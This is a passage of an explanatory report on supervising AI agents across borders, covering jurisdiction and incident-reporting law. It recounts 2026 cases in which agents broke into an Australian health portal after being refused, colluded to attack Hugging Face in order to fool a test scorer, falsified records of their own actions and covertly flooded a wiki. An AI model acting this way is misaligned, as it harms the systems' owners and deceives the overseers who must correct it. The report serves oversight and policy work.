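# Supervising autonomous AI systems across borders

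## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous AI system, and why does it involve several states?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools, without a person approving each step. Leading AI companies began selling agents around 2025, at first to write software and carry out tasks in a web browser, and some customers now give them work that would take a skilled person hours. Public authorities have long supervised banks, airlines and drug makers, but how they might supervise agents is an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that the company that built an agent, the computers it runs on, the customer using it and the people it affects may be in four different countries.

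### What makes a system an agent

A chatbot answers a question with text, and nothing else changes until the user acts on the answer. An agent works towards a goal the user gives it, such as "move our supplier records to the new system by Monday". It drafts a plan, then repeatedly takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan. To do this it needs tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or a connection to another company's software. It usually also needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open its customer's accounts.

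The line between the two is blurred. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on who should pay when agents cause harm, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent when it can work from vaguer goals, take a wider range of actions with greater consequences, and adapt better to changing circumstances. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Its own study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counts a system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions. That test suits a supervisor well enough, since tools and credentials determine what an agent can damage.

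How long agents work unaided depends on the measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), updated its figures in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that the best models now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work between human turns lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one stretch in a thousand ran past 45 minutes.

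These numbers differ more than the facts behind them do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task by how long a human expert needs to do it, not by how long the machine runs. The estimates are also imprecise. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave about 12 hours for one Claude model, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Everyday work is also messier than a test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets the companies' internal data as showing 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents, by the company's own count, completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March.

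### A scale of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does before a person reviews it. Other writers most readily borrow the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which ranks agents by the role that remains for the user. The paper takes one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and shows how the same agent with the same tools would handle it at each level.

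1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page, and takes no action that the user has not asked for or approved.
2. **Collaborator.** User and agent agree on a plan and divide the tasks. The user can edit what the agent produces and take over its share at any moment.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and comes back to the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take the controls.
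4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches a consequential action that requires consent.
5. **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its power. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and can do little harm. An agent with a browser, a code runner and a company's passwords may have low autonomy if it stops to ask before each step. A developer (the company that trains the model) or a deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to work) can therefore choose how much autonomy an agent has, and can change that choice later.

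*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to sort a firm's in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes it. But the scale has gaps as a tool for a public authority. A higher level does not always mean a higher risk. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. Their "user" may also be another AI agent, so the approver is not necessarily human. The most important gap here is that all five roles belong to the user. The scale leaves out the person whose files the agent alters, even though a public authority exists mainly to serve that person.

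### Oversight by a company, supervision by an authority

Human oversight means monitoring and intervention by people at the company that builds or runs the system, such as an engineer who reads an agent's log and switches the agent off. Supervision means monitoring, checking and correction by a public authority or a body that the authority recognises. A supervising official may read the same log as the engineer, but does not need the company's permission.

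A recent case shows how much outside evaluators depend on the developer's permission. In autumn 2026 four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is more openness than most outside reviewers get, but it had no power to insist that the evidence be published. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide whether to grant this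 kind of access, and contrasts this with the standards of independence for bank examiners. METR's work is independent evaluation, meaning testing by people who do not work for the developer, and it can inform supervision but cannot replace it.

A supervisor's work divides into six tasks. The authority has to **set rules** on what agents may do and what records their makers and users must keep. It may also **admit** systems, deciding which ones can enter the market. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they can use the road, and Interface observed in April 2025 that agents had no comparable regime. Feng and colleagues propose something close to one, in which a developer would give a working agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. The body would run private tests and issue a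 certificate, which would have to be renewed if the agent were given a new tool or working environment. Because the body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, the scheme amounts to supervision only if an authority backs it.

Once agents are in use, the authority has to **observe** them through routine reports and operating data, and **investigate** when something goes wrong, with the power to demand logs and question staff. It also has to **intervene**, for example by ordering a company to stop an agent, remove one of its tools or withdraw it from sale, and **sanction** those who broke the rules. An authority can write rules and impose fines from its own offices, as long as the person or company it fines is within its reach. But to observe, investigate and intervene, it needs access to the logs, the machines and the people who run them, and with agents these are often in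 another country.

### One agent, four states

Suppose a company in the United States trains a model that runs in a data centre in Ireland. A trading firm in Singapore uses an agent built on the model to tidy up its supplier records, and gives the agent a login to the file server of a supplier in Australia. One night the agent classifies several hundred of the supplier's files as duplicates and overwrites them.

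The United States is the home state, where the developer is established. Ireland and Singapore are both host states, Ireland because the agent runs there and Singapore because its developer offers it there. Australia is the affected state, where the agent's actions take effect. If each country's law gives its authority full power over the companies on its soil, the position is roughly this:

| State | Who is there | What its authority can see | What it can control |
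|---|---|---|---|
| United States (home state) | The developer | Training records, safety tests, requests that reach the model | The model: the developer can restrict it or close the customer's account |
| Ireland (host state, where the agent runs) | The data centre | Machines, tenants, network traffic, stored data that may be unreadable without a key | Power and connection: the operator can cut off servers, with everything else on them |
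| Singapore (host state, where the customer is) | The deployer | The agent's instructions, its credentials, its approval settings | The job: the firm can stop the agent and revoke its passwords |
| Australia (affected state) | The owner of the files | The damage, and the login that caused it | The supplier's own server: the owner can block the login and restore backups |

No single row of the table explains the overwriting. The Australian authority has evidence of the damage and very little else. It may not even know that an agent was involved, since the login belongs to a business partner and looks like any other. Interface calls this problem invisibility. The overwriting was caused partly by the instructions, which are in Singapore, and partly by the behaviour of a model whose test results are in the United States.

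Anthropic's account of its own position suggests that even the developer lacks a full record of what an agent does. When customers build agents on its models through its public programming interface, the company has no reliable way to link their separate requests into one continuous run. It cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place, or whether anyone at the customer reviews the output. An American authority with full power over such a developer would get records of separate actions, and would still need the Singapore firm's records to put them in order.

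The means of stopping the agent are just as scattered. The Singapore firm can stop it with the least disruption. If nobody there responds, the developer can close the firm's account, but that may also halt the firm's other agents. The Irish data centre can only shut down the machine running the agent, which it may have trouble identifying.

### Would national supervision be enough?

There are three reasons to think not, and they are not equally strong.

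The first reason is that harm crosses borders. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by Partnership on AI staff and published by Just Security, gives the example of an agent whose coding error opens a security hole in a program. It argues that states can hardly manage such risks alone, and that international law "arguably" obliges them to take care over the agents they let companies develop and deploy on their territory. That duty is uncertain, and even if it exists, the piece acknowledges that no central body enforces it. An authority that answers to its own public also has little incentive to spend time on damage abroad. A regulator in Washington, for example, is unlikely to give priority to a few hundred files lost in Australia.

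As the Australian case shows, evidence about an agent and control over it can also be in another country, and for most countries this is normal. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports on an index of 67 agents in which 67% of the developers were in the United States and 12% in China, so almost every other government deals mainly with foreign developers. A government can regulate the firms that use agents in its territory, but the safety tests are done elsewhere and are often not public. Fewer than 10% of developers in the index reported an external safety evaluation.

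The remaining worry is that firms will move to lenient states. This argument is based on incentives, and its strength depends on the firm. A deployer can rent servers in another country within a day, or hire its agent through a subsidiary. A frontier developer would have to move its researchers and its largest customers' contracts, and would probably still want to sell in the market it had left. Even the milder claim, that strict liability makes companies hold back new products, rests on limited evidence, as Interface admits.

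The opposing view is that strong national law would be enough. AI Frontiers concludes from its figures that efforts to govern agents should, at least initially, focus primarily on the United States. A further argument, which the article does not make, is that if American law required American developers to build in logs, limits and a working off-switch, customers in Singapore and their suppliers in Australia would benefit without a treaty. Host states could also set their own conditions for the right to sell. Courts would handle some of the remaining cases, since tort law, which provides compensation for harm, already covers AI in principle. Interface proposes that tort law shift responsibility towards developers as the user's control shrinks. Even Just Security, which argues for global governance, says that accountability ultimately depends on states and their domestic legal systems.

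This is a good argument about rules and admission. A few home states could settle most of what a frontier model may do before anyone uses it, and an international body that tried to do this without their cooperation would have few means of doing it. The argument is weaker during an incident, when the agent is still running. The Australian authority then needs the Singapore firm's logs and someone abroad who will stop the agent at its request. A well-drafted American statute provides neither unless it also obliges American officials to help foreign ones. The argument also assumes that the home state wants to legislate and will keep wanting to, so a government with no frontier developer of its own would be relying heavily on another country's legislature.

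## What happened when AI agents crossed borders in 2026, and how are such incidents reported?

In 2026, an agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. The government first heard of it twelve weeks later, by email. By then OpenAI's agents had also attacked another American company, and reports of similar cases had named Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies whose agents caused them.

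### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal test of an unreleased model, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released in November, puts the break-in at about four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian eastern time. OpenAI said the agent also read parts of the portal's program files and left a small test file on the server, but that there was no evidence it had reached patient records.

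Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor". The government was angrier about the delay between the break-in and OpenAI's email. The dates usually given, 18 June for the break-in and 10 September for the email, are 84 days apart, but the first is the American date and the second is the Australian date. The actual gap is 83 days, because it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in.

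OpenAI did not know about the break-in for much of that time. Its security team found it while searching old test runs and had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the delay had been a mistake. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

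Australia caused some of the delay itself. OpenAI had written to an address where the public can report security flaws, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not look at the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard a day later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. A legal deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened these last two weeks. Australia would have needed a monitored contact point and staff who knew whom to tell next.

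OpenAI has since become faster at detecting and reporting incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's testimony that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that it told the government of New South Wales about a further hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that the company is also reviewing its agent tests back to November 2025. By the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

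### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and had tried to keep them off the internet.

There had been warnings before the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began behaving unexpectedly on 8 May, and by late May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. They shut the system down and made repairs, and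 testing resumed on 7 July.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to connect the agents to the intrusion, and they told Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public the next day.

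The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, and the investigators think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

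The investigators acknowledge relying on OpenAI. They had six days on its premises. The company set the period under study, chose and supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it redacted almost nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their remit did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone or how well OpenAI had handled it.

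The investigators had first agreed to two days with a selection of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied almost 1,200, and each return visit led them to revise the report substantially. Their account would have been noticeably different if they had stopped after the first two days, with only the original selection.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

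### The other cases, and the dates

A German website was involved too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks and acknowledged this the day after the researchers published their findings. US Senator Richard Blumenthal then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than the company had disclosed. His letter (Blumenthal, 2026) also cites reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

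Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests had been misconfigured and dated back to April. The evidence about Google is thin. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, reports second-hand that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's dates. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says only that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported similar incidents months after they happened.

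In the table, a dash marks a date missing from these accounts.

| Case | Act | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
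| OpenAI: German wiki | – | – | – | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | – | – | Months after the act |

In all three OpenAI cases, someone other than OpenAI told the public first. The best-documented case, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, is the least international because both companies are American. The evidence that agents cause trouble across borders comes mainly from the Medicare and wiki cases, neither of which caused much damage.

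### Warning sign or engineering failure?

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts convened by the United Nations, published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes the attack as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one way people could lose control of AI, through capable agents that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The panel found that greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and hide what they do. Its most important point for supervision is that failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

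The panel warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it made no recommendations. Its account relies on the two companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research, so OpenAI's limits on what outsiders could see also applied to the panel.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is among those who see these cases as engineering failures. There is considerable evidence for this view. OpenAI let a test continue after an alert, and restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the permitted way, and Wijk and colleagues found that such impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI,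 a badly configured test environment caused a separate incident at Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI. When OpenAI later ran the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor that could exceed 100. If this view is right, the remedy is better test facilities, and talk of losing control is premature.

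But poor containment explains only how the agents were able to attack, not why hundreds of them chose to when they knew they should not. Even OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with their tasks, and also describes the controls that failed. The Medicare case is even harder to explain as an engineering failure, because that agent was doing ordinary research and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and that the agent had looked for a way around it. But the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the case does not show how those products would behave.

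Supervisors can act before this argument is settled. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst for root causes, including how training led to the behaviour. It would prefer that independent researchers lead these investigations, or at least review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more cases across the major companies. If LeCun is right, root cause investigations would find faulty test environments, and other companies could check their own for the same faults.

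### Who has to report, and to whom

Reporting laws apply to what the EU calls a serious incident, broadly an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or exceeds its authorised limits in a way that must be reported. Each law sets its own threshold for reporting, and most thresholds are high.

The EU's AI Act has two separate duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, once the rules for those systems apply. In the Act's definition an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

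- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice sets firm deadlines for reporting under Article 55. Developers who sign it promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

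California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident. Two involve death or injury, either because the developer lost control of a model or because someone gained unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single event. The fourth, which does not require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this,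 in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Is a foreign state told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of the largest general-purpose models, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | No duty to tell states outside the EU |
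| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems, to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 2, 10 or 15 days | Only that EU member state |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |

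California's law almost certainly would not have covered the Medicare case. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's Act was not yet in force and probably would not have covered the case either. In Europe, a leaked set of aggregate statistics is hard to fit into any of the four harms. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, but the EU's AI Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and this one was unreleased. Lawyers could argue over how far that exclusion extends when the developer already sells closely related models.

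The deadlines would have been short enough. Counting from 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August, the code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the reports would have gone to New York, Brussels and California. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. The deadlines also all start when the developer discovers the incident, so only closer monitoring would have shortened the first 54 days.

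The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify under California's law. The fourth kind of incident might apply, because agents falsified records during a test that was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI thought it did, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests.

OpenAI has introduced its own voluntary scheme to address this gap, which it published with six examples on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Any employee can flag a case for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the timetable. OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including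 those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside party, have no fixed deadline, so another incident like the Medicare one could have none. On 18 September, two days after the scheme began, an Australian official asked which category the break-in belonged to, and nobody in the released messages seems to have known.

OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, which would again inform the developer's home country but not the affected one. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. An Australian requirement would at least put the reporting duty in the law of the country that needs the information, provided that the law can reach a developer in San Francisco.

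### What aviation does

Aviation solved a similar problem decades ago. An aircraft may be designed in one country, registered in another, flown by an airline from a third and crash in a fourth. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the state where the accident happens leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the state of the airline. Each of these states may send an accredited representative, with technical advisers, who can visit the site, examine the wreckage, hear from witnesses and review the flight recorder data. A state whose citizens were killed or seriously injured can send an expert with more limited rights.

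The lead investigator should issue a preliminary report within 30 days. The other states then get a draft of the final report and normally have 60 days to comment. The final version should be published within twelve months if possible. Governments can depart from these standards if they notify the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that maintains them, so the system depends on cooperation. The system still gives a small country a recognised right to investigate a foreign manufacturer's aircraft, whereas no country has a recognised right to investigate a foreign developer's agent.

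Annex 13 also separates investigation from blame. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts or regulators who want to punish someone must do so in separate proceedings. Cockpit recordings and witness statements have special protection, because pilots and engineers who expect their words to be used in a prosecution will say less. After the Medicare break-in, Australia instead asked a single taskforce to find out what had happened, review the government's processes and consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime. OpenAI cooperated in public, but a company facing a possible criminal case has a strong reason to let its lawyers decide what it hands over.

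Much of this would carry over. Australia, as the affected state, would lead an inquiry into the Medicare case. The United States, as the home state, would take part in the role of the country of design. A host state with a deployer in it would resemble the state of the airline. With a fixed list of participants and a date for the first report, Australian officials would not have spent several days working out whom to call.

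The notification rule, however, depends on the country where the accident happens knowing about it. A crash is hard to miss, but Services Australia did not notice the break-in. For incidents involving agents, the developer or deployer therefore has to send the first notice abroad.

Access to evidence is the bigger problem. After a crash, investigators take physical possession of the flight recorders, and a country without the right laboratory can ask another to read them. Services Australia could check OpenAI's account of what the agent had done against its own server logs, but the agent's instructions, its reasoning and its earlier attempts elsewhere were on OpenAI's computers. An accredited representative in Canberra with every right in Annex 13 would have had no equivalent of the wreckage to examine. The METR investigators got further, but only because OpenAI invited them. A reader commenting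 on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the same level of access that America's air-accident investigators have, required by law if companies will not grant it. The comparison is apt, and at a minimum the law would have to make developers preserve the records of an incident and let investigators choose what to look at.

Some people will object that keeping blame out of inquiries suits aviation because other laws already deal with blame. Airlines face strict liability for injured passengers, and regulators can ground a fleet. Liability for AI agents is much less settled, so a promise that nobody will use an inquiry's findings in court might leave injured parties with nothing. A narrower promise might protect what engineers tell investigators while leaving the logs open to courts and regulators.

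Aviation also has a system for reporting near misses. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The regulator does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA is trusted with the reports partly because it has no power to punish anyone.

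A similar channel could suit AI companies, where engineers often see trouble before their managers understand it. The alert of 27 June was a near miss of this kind. Under OpenAI's new scheme, an employee could report it, but only to the company's own safety teams. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, but only about critical safety incidents, and the June alert would hardly have qualified. Anonymity would be hard to guarantee because so few companies run frontier models that a description of the test might identify the one involved.

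### A shared registry

If no country sees enough incidents, the obvious remedy is to collect them in one place. An open letter from scientists in October 2026 proposed an incident registry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, laid some of the groundwork in 2025 with *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The framework is voluntary. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory in any report that uses it, so that reports from different countries can be compared. The OECD also separates incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could, so that near misses can be recorded too.

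Volunteers and researchers already keep public lists of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare break-in as incident 1707. Such lists depend largely on press coverage, so this one could not have included the case while only OpenAI knew about it. Supervisors would learn more from an international registry only if it received reports that are not yet public.

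That means deciding who may read an entry and when. If the Medicare flaw had appeared in an open registry on 10 September, anyone could have exploited it until the portal went offline five days later. A sensible registry would immediately notify the affected state in confidence, then publish the entry once the flaw was fixed. The messages about keeping OpenAI quiet suggest that governments may be tempted to delay publication, so it would need a deadline.

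The numbers in a registry would also be easy to misread, because a company that looks harder will find more cases. OpenAI warned that its six published cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than half a million US dollars a day. Anthropic told the hearing it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case. A rival that had searched nothing could also truthfully report no cases. With each entry or report of no incidents, companies would therefore have to state how many runs they had examined and how they had searched them.

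## Which state has authority over an agent that acts in several countries?

Several states usually have authority over such an agent at once. International law lets more than one state regulate the same conduct and has no general rule for ranking their claims. The limits on enforcement are much stricter. A state may normally search premises, seize machines and carry out orders only on its own territory, so a government can be entitled to forbid an agent's conduct but unable to stop it.

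### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers call a state's legal authority over people and events its jurisdiction. States most often claim it on the basis of territory, which lets a state regulate whatever happens within its borders, including an act that starts abroad and finishes at home. A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, on the basis of nationality. The most disputed basis is effects, which a state invokes when conduct takes place entirely abroad but has substantial consequences at home. American courts developed this doctrine from the 1940s to deal with foreign cartels, over the protests of other governments.

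In the leading case, the French steamer Lotus ran into a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish people. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that this did not breach international law, because the effects of his mistake had occurred on a Turkish ship. But the court also held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it. Turkey could try the officer only because he had sailed into port. A state where an agent causes harm may be unable to try the engineers behind it, because they need not enter that state's territory.

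In the example of the overwritten supplier files, all four states have some claim:

| State | Ground for making rules | Whom it can compel | What it needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nationality of the developer; territory, for work done there | The developer | The Singapore firm's instructions, the Australian server's logs |
| Ireland | Territory, because the agent ran on machines there | The data centre | A warning that something is wrong, and the key to any encrypted data |
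| Singapore | Territory and nationality of the deployer | The trading firm | The developer's test results, the Australian evidence |
| Australia | Territory, because the files were on a server there; effects | The supplier, and any foreign firm with staff or property in Australia | The agent's instructions, its logs and someone to stop it |

Australia has the most natural claim to authority but the least power to enforce it. If neither foreign firm has property there, a fine would be hard to collect, since courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. Foreign courts are more willing to enforce a judgment awarding the supplier compensation, and a court in Singapore might well do so. Australian police could ask Singapore and the United States for legal assistance in getting the logs, but that procedure is meant for criminal cases and often takes months. The overwriting may not be a crime,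 since nobody meant to destroy the files.

Governments can partly overcome the difficulty of enforcing their rules on foreign developers by making compliance a condition of selling in their market. A foreign developer with customers and a subsidiary in a country has something to lose there, especially if the market is large. The EU's AI Act relies on this leverage.

### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

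The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It also covers systems whose output people use in the EU (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A non-EU developer of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk.

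Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code;
- require the developer to comply with the rules, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
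- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing access for an evaluation. It therefore has a right to evaluate models without the developer's invitation, which METR's researchers did not have at OpenAI and Anthropic. But if a developer in San Francisco still refused, no European official could enter its offices. The Commission would have to collect the fine from the company's European business and, if that failed, bar the company from the EU market. An order to withdraw a model also applies only in the EU, so customers in Singapore could keep using it.

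The Act may not cover the agent in the example, even though the agent runs in Ireland. Whether it applies depends on where companies offer and use a system and where people use its output, not on where the processor is. The Singapore firm sells nothing in Europe, and the results of the job go to Singapore and Australia. If the American developer also sells its model in the EU, the Commission could examine the model, but it would have little basis for asking about one Singapore customer's file transfer.

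### Does the Act cover agents at all?

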